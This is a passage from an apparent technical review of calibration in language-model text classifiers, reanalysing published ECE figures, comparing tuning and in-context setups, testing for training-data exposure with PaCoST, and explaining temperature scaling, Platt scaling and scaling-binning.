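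| Dataset and setup | Accuracy | Published ECE | Highest ECE that NLL allows | Inferred mean confidence | Inferred confidence − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, zero-shot | 0.947 | 0.907 | 0.14 | 0.960 | +0.01 |
| SST-2, ICL | 0.952 | 0.915 | 0.13 | 0.963 | +0.01 |
| SST-2, SFT | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.19 | 0.985 | +0.03 |
| SST-2, SICL | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.24 | 0.989 | +0.03 |
| RTE, zero-shot | 0.866 | 0.809 | 0.29 | 0.943 | +0.08 |
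| RTE, ICL | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.25 | 0.931 | +0.05 |
| RTE, SFT | 0.888 | 0.842 | 0.36 | 0.954 | +0.07 |
| RTE, SICL | 0.886 | 0.876 | 0.67 | 0.990 | +0.10 |

The last two columns are an inference from the published figures, and Li and colleagues do not report it. Comparing the accuracy with the probability of the label that the model rejected (0.040 against 0.947 in the zero-shot case) is a related mistake that would produce the same numbers. The inferred gaps are only a lower bound on the true ECE, because overconfident and underconfident bins may partly cancel out.

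A bug that counted every answer as wrong fits the published figures less well. The published ECE would then equal the mean confidence, which for SICL on RTE would be 0.876. With two labels, that mean confidence requires an average entropy of at least 0.17, or 0.09 if the paper averages entropy over the two labels. The minimum occurs when a quarter of the texts have a confidence of 0.5 and the rest have a confidence of 1. The paper reports an entropy of only 0.015 for the label probabilities in this setup. The mean confidence of 0.990 inferred from swapped labels fits that figure, since it requires an entropy of at least 0.014, or half that if averaged.

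The ACL Anthology, which hosts the published version of the paper by Li and colleagues, lists no correction. They have released their code, so rerunning the evaluation could show whether one is needed.

If the reconstruction is right, Flan-T5 was close to calibrated on SST-2 in every setup, at least on average, whereas Li and colleagues took the high ECEs as a sign of miscalibration on both SST-2 and RTE. The reconstruction would also change the order of the setups on RTE. SFT has a higher published ECE than zero-shot (0.842 against 0.809) but a slightly smaller inferred gap (0.066 against 0.076). The difference between the gaps is too small to mean much, because the RTE accuracies are consistent with a test set of 277 texts, on which the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.02.

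NLL gives a view of these two datasets that doesn't depend on the doubtful values, and it favours the untuned setups.

| Dataset | NLL, zero-shot | NLL, ICL | NLL, SFT | NLL, SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.147 | 0.135 | 0.215 | 0.271 |
| RTE | 0.344 | 0.291 | 0.442 | 1.123 |

Training made the probabilities worse on both datasets even though accuracy did not fall, as would be expected if the model became more certain of its remaining mistakes. With three runs, the effect is clear only for SICL on RTE. For the other tuned setups, results varied between runs about as much as the averages differ.

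### Does having seen the dataset decide which setup is better calibrated?

Li and colleagues advise supervised tuning for unseen datasets because it gives more accurate labels and more trustworthy confidence. For seen datasets, they suggest in-context learning with a correction, since tuning is more likely to make the model overconfident. Their claim about accuracy on unseen datasets is well supported, but their claims about calibration have one exception among the seen datasets and one among the unseen.

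Flan-T5's training data included ANLI, but tuning still lowered its ECE there, from 0.356 to 0.316 with SFT and 0.280 with SICL. NLL also fell, from 4.75 to 2.26 and 1.92 respectively. Flan-T5 had not seen Hate Speech, but SFT raised its ECE there from 0.318 to 0.354. That increase is about one standard deviation between runs (0.036), so it may be due to chance. Still, SFT on 50 labelled comments did not make the model's confidence more reliable, although it raised accuracy by 20 points.

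With Batch Calibration, the recommended correction, the rule partly holds on ANLI, where ICL reaches an accuracy of 0.613 and an ECE of 0.043. However, Batch Calibration also helps the tuned classifiers.

Whether confidence rises by more than accuracy is a better predictor of the change in ECE. As with the Winogrande results, mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the classifier is overconfident in every confidence bin.

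| Dataset | Seen | Training texts | Change in accuracy, zero-shot to SFT | Highest mean confidence, zero-shot | Highest mean confidence, SFT | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Yes | 50 | +0.09 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.04 |
| SST-5 | Unclear | 50 | −0.02 | 0.67 | 0.91 | +0.26 |
| Hate Speech | No | 50 | +0.20 | 0.71 | 0.95 | +0.04 |
| Manifestos | No | 800 | +0.17 | 0.64 | 0.58 | −0.23 |

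With 50 training texts, SFT seems to have pushed mean confidence above 0.9 whether or not the model had seen the dataset. ECE was then roughly the gap between that confidence and the accuracy on new texts. ECE improved on ANLI because zero-shot confidence was already almost as high and accuracy rose. It got much worse on SST-5 because zero-shot confidence had been moderate and accuracy did not rise.

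Manifestos, the exception, had 16 times as many training texts. At eight texts per step, 50 steps take the model through a set of 50 texts about seven times but cover only half of a set of 800. Training on Manifestos could therefore stop, after five checks without improvement, before the model had seen many texts twice. On the smaller datasets, it had seen every text several times before training could stop. This would explain the low confidence on Manifestos and is consistent with the view that overconfidence comes from fitting the training labels too well.

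Training-set size therefore makes the rule hard to test. SFT lowered ECE on two of the three unseen datasets, Manifestos and NLU++. Manifestos had 800 training texts, and NLU++, as explained below, had many more training questions than its 50 sentences suggest. SFT did not lower ECE on Hate Speech, the only unseen dataset with just 50 training examples. All three datasets that Flan-T5 had certainly seen also had 50 training examples.

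The unseen datasets also have labels that are hard to apply without examples. The Hate Speech labels are based on a numerical score, where comments above 0.5 count as hateful and those below −1 as supportive, but the prompt includes only the names "hate", "neutral" and "support". In Manifestos, a model without examples has to infer what "fabric of society" covers from the label alone. A model can learn these boundaries from labelled texts, so tuning might help less on an unseen dataset with self-explanatory labels.

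Many of these probabilities were poor as measured by NLL, with or without tuning. Giving three labels equal probability would result in an NLL of 1.10, and all four setups did worse than that on ANLI and Hate Speech. On Hate Speech, NLL ranged from 1.21 with ICL to 4.47 with SFT, although SFT was right far more often. On Manifestos, the tuned classifiers had NLLs of 2.07 and 2.03, barely better than the 2.08 from giving all eight labels equal probability. On SST-5, where equal probabilities would result in an NLL of 1.61, SFT raised NLL from 1.18 to 3.20.

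### SFT against SICL

Li and colleagues report that SICL's ECE was 0.05 lower than SFT's, averaged over the datasets they treat as unseen. Most of that difference comes from Hate Speech, where SICL's ECE was 0.161 lower. It was 0.043 lower on SST-5 and 0.009 lower on NLU++, but slightly higher on Manifestos.

The Hate Speech result is also the least stable. SICL's ECE of 0.193 has a standard deviation of 0.113 over the three runs. (The paper calls such figures variances, but three ECEs averaging 0.193 could not have a variance that large.) In a further experiment, Li and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts during training. With eight wordings, the order reversed, and SICL had a higher ECE than SFT on both Hate Speech (0.403 against 0.335) and SST-5 (0.403 against 0.362). The evidence that SICL is better calibrated than SFT is therefore weak, and any advantage seems to depend on the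 details of training.

### The very low ECE on NLU++

SICL's ECE of 0.002 on NLU++ is by far the lowest in the comparison, but this is probably due in large part to how the task was set up. A customer's sentence can express several intents at once. Li and colleagues therefore follow the format of *SQATIN* (Razumovskaia, Glavaš and colleagues, 2023), which uses a separate yes-or-no question for each possible intent. In a hotel example from *SQATIN*, "wanna change my room reservation" has three intents: change, room and booking. The right answer for every other intent is "no".

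Suppose there are 40 possible intents and each sentence has three. Then 92.5% of the correct answers are "no". A classifier that always answered "no" with a confidence of 0.925 would have an ECE of zero even though it never detected an intent.

The tuned classifiers do detect intents, with an F1 of about 0.8, but the many easy "no" answers still keep their ECE low. In the invented example, suppose a classifier finds 80% of the intents and is right in 80% of its "yes" answers. It misses an intent in 1.5% of all questions and raises a false alarm in another 1.5%, so it is right 97% of the time. Even with complete confidence in every answer, its ECE would be only 0.03. A bank that acts on the "yes" answers would find 20% of them wrong, so it would need the calibration of those answers alone, which an ECE over all the questions doesn't give.

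The format also multiplies the training data. With 40 intents, 50 sentences would make 2,000 questions, so "50 training examples" means something different here than on SST-5.

The large gain in F1 is easier to trust because Razumovskaia and colleagues found a similar one. In their experiments, a smaller model, Flan-T5-base, improved its F1 on the banking sentences from 0.219 without training to 0.858 after training on about 100 of them.

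### A larger model and more training data

Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with Flan-T5-XL, which has 2.85 billion weights. For this model they trained LoRA adapters.

| Dataset | Measure | Zero-shot | ICL | SFT | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | Accuracy | 0.528 | 0.506 | 0.529 | 0.535 |
| | ECE | 0.231 | 0.307 | 0.169 | 0.174 |
| Manifestos | Accuracy | 0.284 | 0.314 | 0.370 | 0.383 |
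| | ECE | 0.451 | 0.384 | 0.112 | 0.107 |
| Hate Speech | Accuracy | 0.543 | 0.528 | 0.644 | 0.628 |
| | ECE | 0.231 | 0.194 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

Here tuning lowered ECE on all three datasets, including Hate Speech and SST-5, where SFT had raised it for the smaller model. SICL and SFT had almost the same ECE on SST-5 and Manifestos, while on Hate Speech SICL's was about 0.03 lower. (The zero-shot ECEs for SST-5 and Hate Speech agree to four decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

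On SST-5, ECE fell because SFT lowered the model's confidence, with almost no change in accuracy. The tuned model's mean confidence was at most 0.70, compared with at most 0.91 for Flan-T5-large. Perhaps the adapters had not fitted the 50 training labels as closely when training stopped. Model size and training method both differed, so the comparison can't show which kept confidence down.

Li and colleagues also ran the larger model on SST-2, and its published ECEs of 0.929 to 0.938 have the same problem as before. If the labels were swapped, mean confidence would be within 0.003 of accuracy in all four setups, and tuning would not have visibly worsened average calibration on a dataset the model had certainly seen.

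In a last check, the researchers trained Flan-T5-large on several hundred SST-5 reviews instead of 50. F1 rose and ECE fell for both SFT and SICL, while the F1 of ICL stayed about the same. Flan-T5 may have already seen SST-5, but that cannot explain the improvement because the model and dataset did not change. Samplawski and colleagues found the same pattern for SFT on Winogrande.

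## Seen and unseen data: mechanisms and further evidence

Li and colleagues advise tuning for unseen datasets, meaning those absent from the model's earlier training, and in-context learning for seen ones. Other studies examine what happens when a fine-tuned classifier is applied to texts from another domain, or when the training questions go beyond what the model can already answer. These questions are separate from whether the model has seen the data. Flan-T5's training included ANLI, yet without further tuning the model labelled only 52% of ANLI's texts correctly. It could well label a film review published yesterday correctly, even though that review was not in its training data.

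| Meaning of "unseen" | Comparison it permits | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset absent from earlier training | One model on a seen and an unseen dataset | Difficulty, number of labels, training-set size |
| Texts from outside the fine-tuning domain | One fine-tuned model on two test sets | Difficulty |
| Training questions that the model cannot yet answer | Two copies of a model, fine-tuned on different questions and tested on the same ones | Difficulty of the training questions |

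Comparing datasets is the weakest design because they differ in so many ways. Comparing training questions is much cleaner, since both copies of the model start from the same weights and take the same test. But this comparison doesn't directly test the advice of Li and colleagues, because a model can answer many questions that were never in its training data.

### Fine-tuning on questions the model can already answer

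Wang and colleagues, who developed CogCalib, sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA by how Llama 3 8B answered them before fine-tuning. They put each question into ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and sampled answers at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. They counted a question as known if the model's most probable answer was right under every prompt, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer at either temperature. They left out the questions in between.

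They then built six training sets of equal size, with unknown and known questions in ratios from 5:0 to 0:5. ECE rose with the share of known questions on OpenBookQA and on two datasets outside the training domain, ARC-Challenge and MathQA. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to raise it. Accuracy showed no regular pattern. Wang and colleagues give these ECEs only as graphs, so the size of the effect is hard to state exactly. ECE also rose with the share of known questions in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

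During training on known questions, confidence kept climbing after accuracy had levelled off, whereas during training on unknown questions the two rose together. Discrimination was also worse after training on known questions. After 600 steps, average confidence was above 0.85 for right and wrong answers alike, and AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that known questions resemble what the model learned before fine-tuning, so it fits them quickly and further training only raises its confidence. The way they selected the questions may be enough to explain the result. Fine-tuning tends to match confidence to training accuracy, and the model gets known questions right from the start, so training on them pushes its confidence towards 1. Its first choice is always wrong on the unknown questions, so training on those begins by lowering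 the probability of that choice. The test questions are a mixture of known and unknown, so neither set resembles them, but the unknown set at least trains the model on cases where its first choice is wrong.

This account fits one exception to the advice of Li and colleagues. ANLI was seen, but Flan-T5 got almost half of it wrong, so many of the 50 training texts were probably unknown in the sense used here. SFT lowered ECE on it. The account does not fit the other exception, Hate Speech, where Flan-T5 was wrong even more often and SFT still raised ECE slightly.

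Wang and colleagues found that deleting known questions from the training set did not consistently improve calibration. Removing 25% of the known questions improved it on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. One possible reason is that deletion shrinks the training set, whereas the six sets in the main experiment were all the same size. In Winogrande experiments by Samplawski and colleagues, smaller training sets were associated with higher ECE.

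All these tasks are question answering. In sentiment or topic classification, a "known" text would be a text the model already labels the same way the annotators did. The same mechanism could operate there, but this study doesn't test it.

### CogCalib

CogCalib keeps the known examples but adds a penalty on confidence for them alone. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune briefly in the ordinary way, so that the model adopts the format of the answers.
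2. On a sample of the training questions, record whether the model answers each one correctly and what its loss is. Choose the loss threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.
3. Continue training. If an example's loss is at or below the threshold, treat the example as known and add the penalty. Otherwise use the ordinary loss.
4. Update the threshold at intervals, for example after each pass through the data.

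The penalty can be label smoothing, margin-based smoothing or the confidence penalty. For Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues report a mean reduction in ECE of 57% over seven tasks compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On the five multiple-choice tasks, the reduction averaged 65% over all three penalties. The table adds some results to the Winogrande figures given earlier.

| Model and dataset | ECE, ordinary | Label smoothing | Margin-based smoothing | Confidence penalty |
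|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.165 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| Llama 3 8B, BoolQ | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| Llama 2 13B, OpenBookQA | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.061 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.094 |

The reductions are large, but they are weak evidence about prior knowledge. During training, CogCalib treats a question as known if the model gets it right at that moment, including questions it learned to answer a few steps earlier. Wang and colleagues report that such questions could be identified from the loss with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice tasks. High accuracy is almost guaranteed there, because with two options the model is right only when it gives the correct answer a probability above 0.5, which means a loss below 0.69. On open-ended questions, where no such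 rule applies, the accuracy was about 84%.

Their figures also imply that roughly nine in ten Winogrande questions counted as known over the course of training, so CogCalib differs from an ordinary penalty on only about one example in ten. The model still gets those examples wrong, which may be why exempting them from the penalty protected accuracy.

### Texts from outside the fine-tuning domain

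Research on domain shift began with much smaller models. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT on three tasks and tested each model on a related but different dataset. They trained on SWAG, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a situation, and tested on HellaSWAG, a version designed to be difficult for such models. In the other two pairs, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MNLI) or whether two sentences mean the same thing (QQP and TwitterPPDB).

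| RoBERTa trained on → tested on | Accuracy, in domain | Accuracy, out of domain | ECE, in domain | ECE, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 0.912 | 0.788 | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | 0.911 | 0.867 | 0.023 | 0.096 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 0.825 | 0.417 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

These fine-tuned models were well calibrated in domain, probably because the training sets were large. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), however, BERT raised accuracy from 0.839 to 0.874 but also raised ECE from 0.040 to 0.095. The paper attributes the higher ECE to the combination of a very large model and limited labelled data. According to *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (2021), smaller models were often as well calibrated as larger ones in domain, but larger ones tended to be better calibrated out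 of domain.

RoBERTa's mean confidence was lower on HellaSWAG, the harder test, than on SWAG, but its accuracy fell further. Its mean confidence was at least 0.81 on SWAG (accuracy minus ECE) and at most 0.54 on HellaSWAG (accuracy plus ECE).

Llama 3 8B shows no such response after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for ordinary fine-tuning and for CogCalib with the confidence penalty. The last four datasets are groups of MMLU questions.

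| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy + ECE | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (in domain) | 0.848 | 0.112 | 0.960 | 0.073 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.841 | 0.135 | 0.976 | 0.049 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.791 | 0.180 | 0.971 | 0.028 |
| Business | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.976 | 0.038 |
| Culture | 0.795 | 0.176 | 0.971 | 0.035 |
| History | 0.776 | 0.192 | 0.968 | 0.063 |
| Psychology | 0.735 | 0.234 | 0.969 | 0.095 |

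If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, a sum between 0.96 and 0.98 on every dataset. In that case, ECE rose out of domain only because the model got more answers wrong. The sum also varies little for two other models that Wang and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA, from 0.92 to 0.96 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.98 to 0.99 for Qwen2.5 7B.

CogCalib's ECE was lower on five of the six outside datasets than on OpenBookQA itself. The penalty may only have lowered confidence to a level that suited harder questions better, without making the model more robust. Desai and Durrett found a clearer case with label smoothing, which raised RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.088 and cut it on HellaSWAG from 0.119 to 0.021. A method that lowers confidence everywhere will improve calibration wherever accuracy has dropped by about the same amount, but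 it doesn't make the model better at detecting that the texts have changed.

### Fine-tuned encoders against zero-shot models

Someone whose labelled texts all come from another domain can fine-tune a model on them or use a zero-shot model. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared the two options on ten social-media datasets in five languages. The task was to label each text as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders (models that process text without generating it), tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on each dataset and also tested every version on every other dataset.

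The zero-shot systems included Jev and two other "decision models", OpenAI Decisions and the small open model Strands Decider 2B. Piccolo and colleagues also read label probabilities from two general models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B. They recalibrated every system by temperature scaling, which divides the label scores by a single number, T, chosen using labelled texts. The Brier score here covers all four labels and runs from 0 to 2.

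| System | ECE | ECE, recalibrated | Brier | Brier, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 | 0.301 |
| tabularisai, same dataset | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
| XLM-EMO, same dataset | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
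| tabularisai, other dataset | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 | 0.440 |
| XLM-EMO, other dataset | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 0.372 |

Before recalibration, the decision models had a lower ECE than the encoders, even when the encoders had trained on the same dataset, and the 95% intervals for these differences exclude zero. The encoders were far too confident. Their average T was 2.8, which in a two-label task would turn a confidence of 0.99 into 0.84. The choice of checkpoint may be part of the cause. Training ran for up to 20 passes, and Piccolo and colleagues kept the version with the best validation F1, which does not depend on confidence.

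Recalibration removed the difference for encoders tested on their own dataset. For encoders from another dataset, it lowered ECE to 0.059, but their Brier scores stayed much worse than the decision models'. Rescaling can't correct wrong labels, and tabularisai's F1 fell from 0.717 on its own dataset to 0.553 on others. Some of the remaining ECE in every row is probably due to chance, since the two smallest test sets have only 163 and 256 texts.

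These figures overstate how well recalibration works out of domain, because Piccolo and colleagues chose T using labelled texts from the target dataset. A user without such texts would have to take T from the training dataset, which gave ECEs of 0.120 for tabularisai and 0.101 for XLM-EMO. Both are still higher than the decision models' ECEs without any recalibration. Using a temperature from another task can also make calibration worse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions, and applied the temperature from that task to ARC-Challenge, ECE rose from 0.159 to 0.379. Confidence was an average over the tokens of a written answer for HotpotQA but the probability of a single option for ARC-Challenge, which may explain why the temperature transferred so badly.

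All ten datasets are public, and Piccolo and colleagues cannot rule out that the closed models trained on them, which could explain part of the zero-shot models' advantage.

### How to find out what a model has seen

The developers of a few models have published the training mixture. Li and colleagues inferred from the Flan collection which datasets Flan-T5 had seen. In the emotion study, Piccolo and colleagues excluded SemEval-2018 from all tests of XLM-EMO because the model's published training data include that dataset.

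A list of this kind is better evidence of exposure than of its absence, because a dataset missing from the mixture may still have been on the web pages used for pretraining. Those pages can also contain a dataset's texts without their labels. For example, party manifestos are public documents, so Flan-T5 may have been trained on sentences from the Manifestos dataset without the policy areas that annotators assigned to them. Release dates can rule out exposure, since a dataset that first appeared after a model's training ended cannot have been part of it.

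When neither is available, an evaluator can rephrase the test items. A model that has learned the task should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has memorised the items should do better on the original wording. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, apply this idea to confidence. Their test, Paired Confidence Significance Testing, has four steps:

1. Have another language model rephrase each question without changing the right answer.
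2. Let the model under test answer both versions.
3. Measure its confidence in each answer with P(True).
4. Subtract the confidence for the rephrased question from that for the original. If the average difference d is significantly above zero, suspect that the model trained on the benchmark.

The last step uses a paired t-test, with t = d / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions.

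To check the method, Zhang, Lin and Wan used WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge that was newer than the models they tested. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct on the answers to 1,000 of its biology questions and held out 400 other questions. The table gives the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if confidence did not favour the original wording.

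| Model | 1,000 training questions | 400 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, after training on WMDP | 0.00000006 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, after training on WMDP | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2, original | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, original | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The test flagged only the two models that had been trained on the benchmark, even with just 100 questions. An older method, which prompts a model to reproduce the benchmark's text, missed both and wrongly flagged the two original models.

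Zhang, Lin and Wan then tested ten open models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and Winogrande. Of the 60 combinations, 24 had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about three. Seven remain significant after a strict correction for 60 tests. Zhang, Lin and Wan do not say which model is which, so the results can't help someone choose a classifier. Clumsy rephrasing is another possible cause of lower confidence, although it produced no false alarms on WMDP.

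The test has further limits for research on calibration. Its p-value does not measure the size of the difference in confidence. With 400 questions and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average difference of just two percentage points gives a t of 2 and counts as significant. The test also measures confidence but not accuracy. If exposure raised both by the same amount, PaCoST would detect the rise in confidence, but calibration would be no worse. If a researcher used PaCoST to pick out the seen datasets and then found higher confidence on them, the finding would be partly circular, because PaCoST itself selects datasets by confidence. PaCoST also needs token probabilities and tests whole benchmarks, not single items.

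### Separating exposure from difficulty

Knowing which datasets a model has seen would not be enough to test the advice of Li and colleagues, because seen datasets also tend to be easier for the model, and difficulty by itself affects calibration. Without tuning, Flan-T5 was right far more often on SST-2 and RTE than on Manifestos and Hate Speech.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared confidence with accuracy in 11 models on six question sets. The models' stated numerical confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were consistently underconfident. Psychologists have long known of this pattern in people and call it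 the hard-easy effect.

It arises whenever confidence follows accuracy only partly. Suppose that from one dataset to another, mean confidence equals a + b × accuracy, with b below 1. Then

confidence − accuracy = a − (1 − b) × accuracy

and overconfidence grows as accuracy falls, whatever the model has or has not seen.

Datasets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, in which the type of question stays the same. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. Michael and colleagues then estimated the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty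 and 0 if it adjusts fully. The slope averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the others, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996.

The slopes come from stated confidences, so they may not apply to label probabilities. But Llama 3 8B's constant confidence across seven test sets is an extreme case of the same effect.

Zhang, Lin and Wan's check on WMDP comes close to the experiment that would separate exposure from difficulty, since they had copies of a model with and without the exposure. They report no accuracy or ECE for those copies, however, and their 400 comparison questions came from the rest of WMDP, so they may have differed in difficulty from the 1,000 biology questions. A fuller version could run as follows:

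1. Take a labelled dataset that is newer than the model, and split it at random into texts for exposure, texts for tuning and texts for testing.
2. Train two copies of a base model on the same general instruction mixture. Add the exposure texts to one copy's mixture, and equally many texts from an unrelated dataset to the other's.
3. Turn each copy into a zero-shot, in-context, SFT and SICL classifier, using the same 50 tuning texts.
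4. Record accuracy, mean confidence and ECE on the test texts.
5. Repeat with several easy and several difficult datasets, and with several random seeds.

The dataset is then the same for both copies, so they differ only in exposure. If the advice of Li and colleagues holds for calibration, SFT should raise ECE more (or lower it less) in the exposed copy, on easy and difficult datasets alike. Exposure will probably also raise zero-shot accuracy, which could produce the same result indirectly. The difficult datasets help to check for this, because an exposed copy that is right on 70% of a difficult dataset can be compared with an unexposed copy that is right on 70% of an easier one. If the two respond to tuning in the same way, the effect depends on how well the model already does the task, which a user could measure on a small labelled sample without knowing anything about the training data.

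## Correcting confidence after training

A correction applied after training adjusts a classifier's confidences without changing the model's weights, unlike the training-time penalties described earlier. Most corrections learn the adjustment from labelled texts, but some need only unlabelled texts or the labelled examples already in the prompt.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every label's score z by one positive number T before the softmax:

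P(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling uses the same operation as the temperature setting for sampling, but to compute a confidence. Suppose a message gets scores of 4 for "refund", 1 for "delivery" and 0 for "password". At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 2 the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. "Refund" is still the predicted label, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest. Accuracy therefore stays the same, as does AUROC when there are only two labels.

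*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains that Guo and colleagues choose the temperature T that minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled texts. If a two-label classifier always has a score gap of 4, its confidence is 0.98. If it is right on 80% of the labelled texts, the best T is 2.9, which lowers the confidence to 0.80 and the NLL from 0.82 to 0.50.

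When the gaps vary, the best T for two labels satisfies

Σ gap × (confidence − outcome) = 0

where the outcome is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. So T makes overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, with more weight on texts where the scores are far apart. This works well if the classifier is too confident nearly everywhere, as many fine-tuned ones are. If it is too confident on some texts and not confident enough on others, one number can't correct both.

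In the same example, the corrected confidence equals the accuracy on the labelled texts, so its precision depends on how many texts are labelled. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 0.08 with 25 texts, 0.04 with 100 and 0.02 with 400.

The texts used to fit the temperature T must not come from the fine-tuning set. If a classifier labels all its training texts correctly, its NLL on them is lowest as T approaches zero, so fitting T on those texts would make it more overconfident. Guo and colleagues assume a held-out set from the same distribution as the test texts, and note that it can be the same validation set used to choose training settings.

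### Platt scaling and its relatives

Platt scaling is older and applies to two labels. It takes the score z for one label, such as the log-odds of Positive, and learns two numbers, a and b:

P(Positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Here a is equivalent to 1/T, while b shifts every prediction towards one label. Temperature scaling has no such shift, so it can't correct a model's preference for one label. In the earlier GPT-3 example, where Positive was the better choice only when its probability was above 0.68, the correction is a = 1 and b = −0.75. Some predictions change from Positive to Negative, so Platt scaling can change accuracy as well as confidence. It has only one more parameter to learn, so it needs about as many labelled texts as temperature scaling, plus enough texts with each label to estimate the shift.

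For more than two labels, vector scaling learns a multiplier and usually an offset for each label. With offsets, the 77 types of banking request require 154 parameters. Matrix scaling lets every score influence every label and requires 6,006 parameters. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that matrix scaling can overfit when there are many labels, since calibration sets are usually small.

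### Scaling-binning

Histogram binning sorts labelled predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin. The conversion table that turned classifier C into classifier B in the first section is an example. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the miscalibration, but every bin needs its own labels. With 30 texts in a bin and an accuracy of 0.8, the replacement value has a standard error of 0.07.

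Kumar and colleagues devised scaling-binning to get by with fewer. It has three steps, each on a separate part of the data:

1. Fit a smooth function, such as Platt scaling, that converts raw confidences into corrected ones.
2. Choose bins so that each holds the same number of corrected confidences.
3. Replace each corrected confidence with the average of the function's values in its bin.

Only the first step uses the labels. If the function's values in a bin range evenly from 0.78 to 0.84, their average over 30 texts has a standard error of 0.003, far less than the 0.07 from averaging outcomes. For B bins and a target error of ε, histogram binning needs a number of labels proportional to B/ε², while scaling-binning needs a number proportional to 1/ε² + B. With ten bins and a target of 0.05, these expressions equal 4,000 and 410. They omit constant and logarithmic factors, so only their ratio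 is informative.

In tests with 100 bins, scaling-binning's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on one image dataset and one fifth as large on another. Scaling-binning also outputs only one confidence value per bin, so an evaluator can measure its calibration without the cancellation inside bins that hides errors after temperature scaling. Giving all texts in a bin the same confidence loses some discrimination, but Kumar and colleagues show that the loss is small if there are many bins.

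### Why temperature scaling worked in one study and not in another

Li and colleagues applied temperature scaling to all four setups on SST-5, Hate Speech and Manifestos, with one run each. ECE fell in all 12 cases, from a range of 0.18 to 0.47 before scaling to a range of 0.03 to 0.09 after it. On SST-5 after SFT, for example, ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.080.

Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling barely helped in-context classifiers. They tested Llama 2 7B with zero to eight examples and fitted each correction on the training split in three ways: once on zero-shot prompts, separately for each number of examples, or separately for each fixed prompt. The table gives the average ECE over the six numbers of examples, recalculated from the individual results. Several of the published averages don't match those results. For instance, the paper reports 0.139 for SST-2 with one temperature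 per number of examples, but the six values average 0.082.

| Correction and how it was fitted | SST-2 | CB | RTE | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.099 | 0.209 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Temperature, zero-shot prompts | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Temperature, per number of examples | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Temperature, per prompt | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
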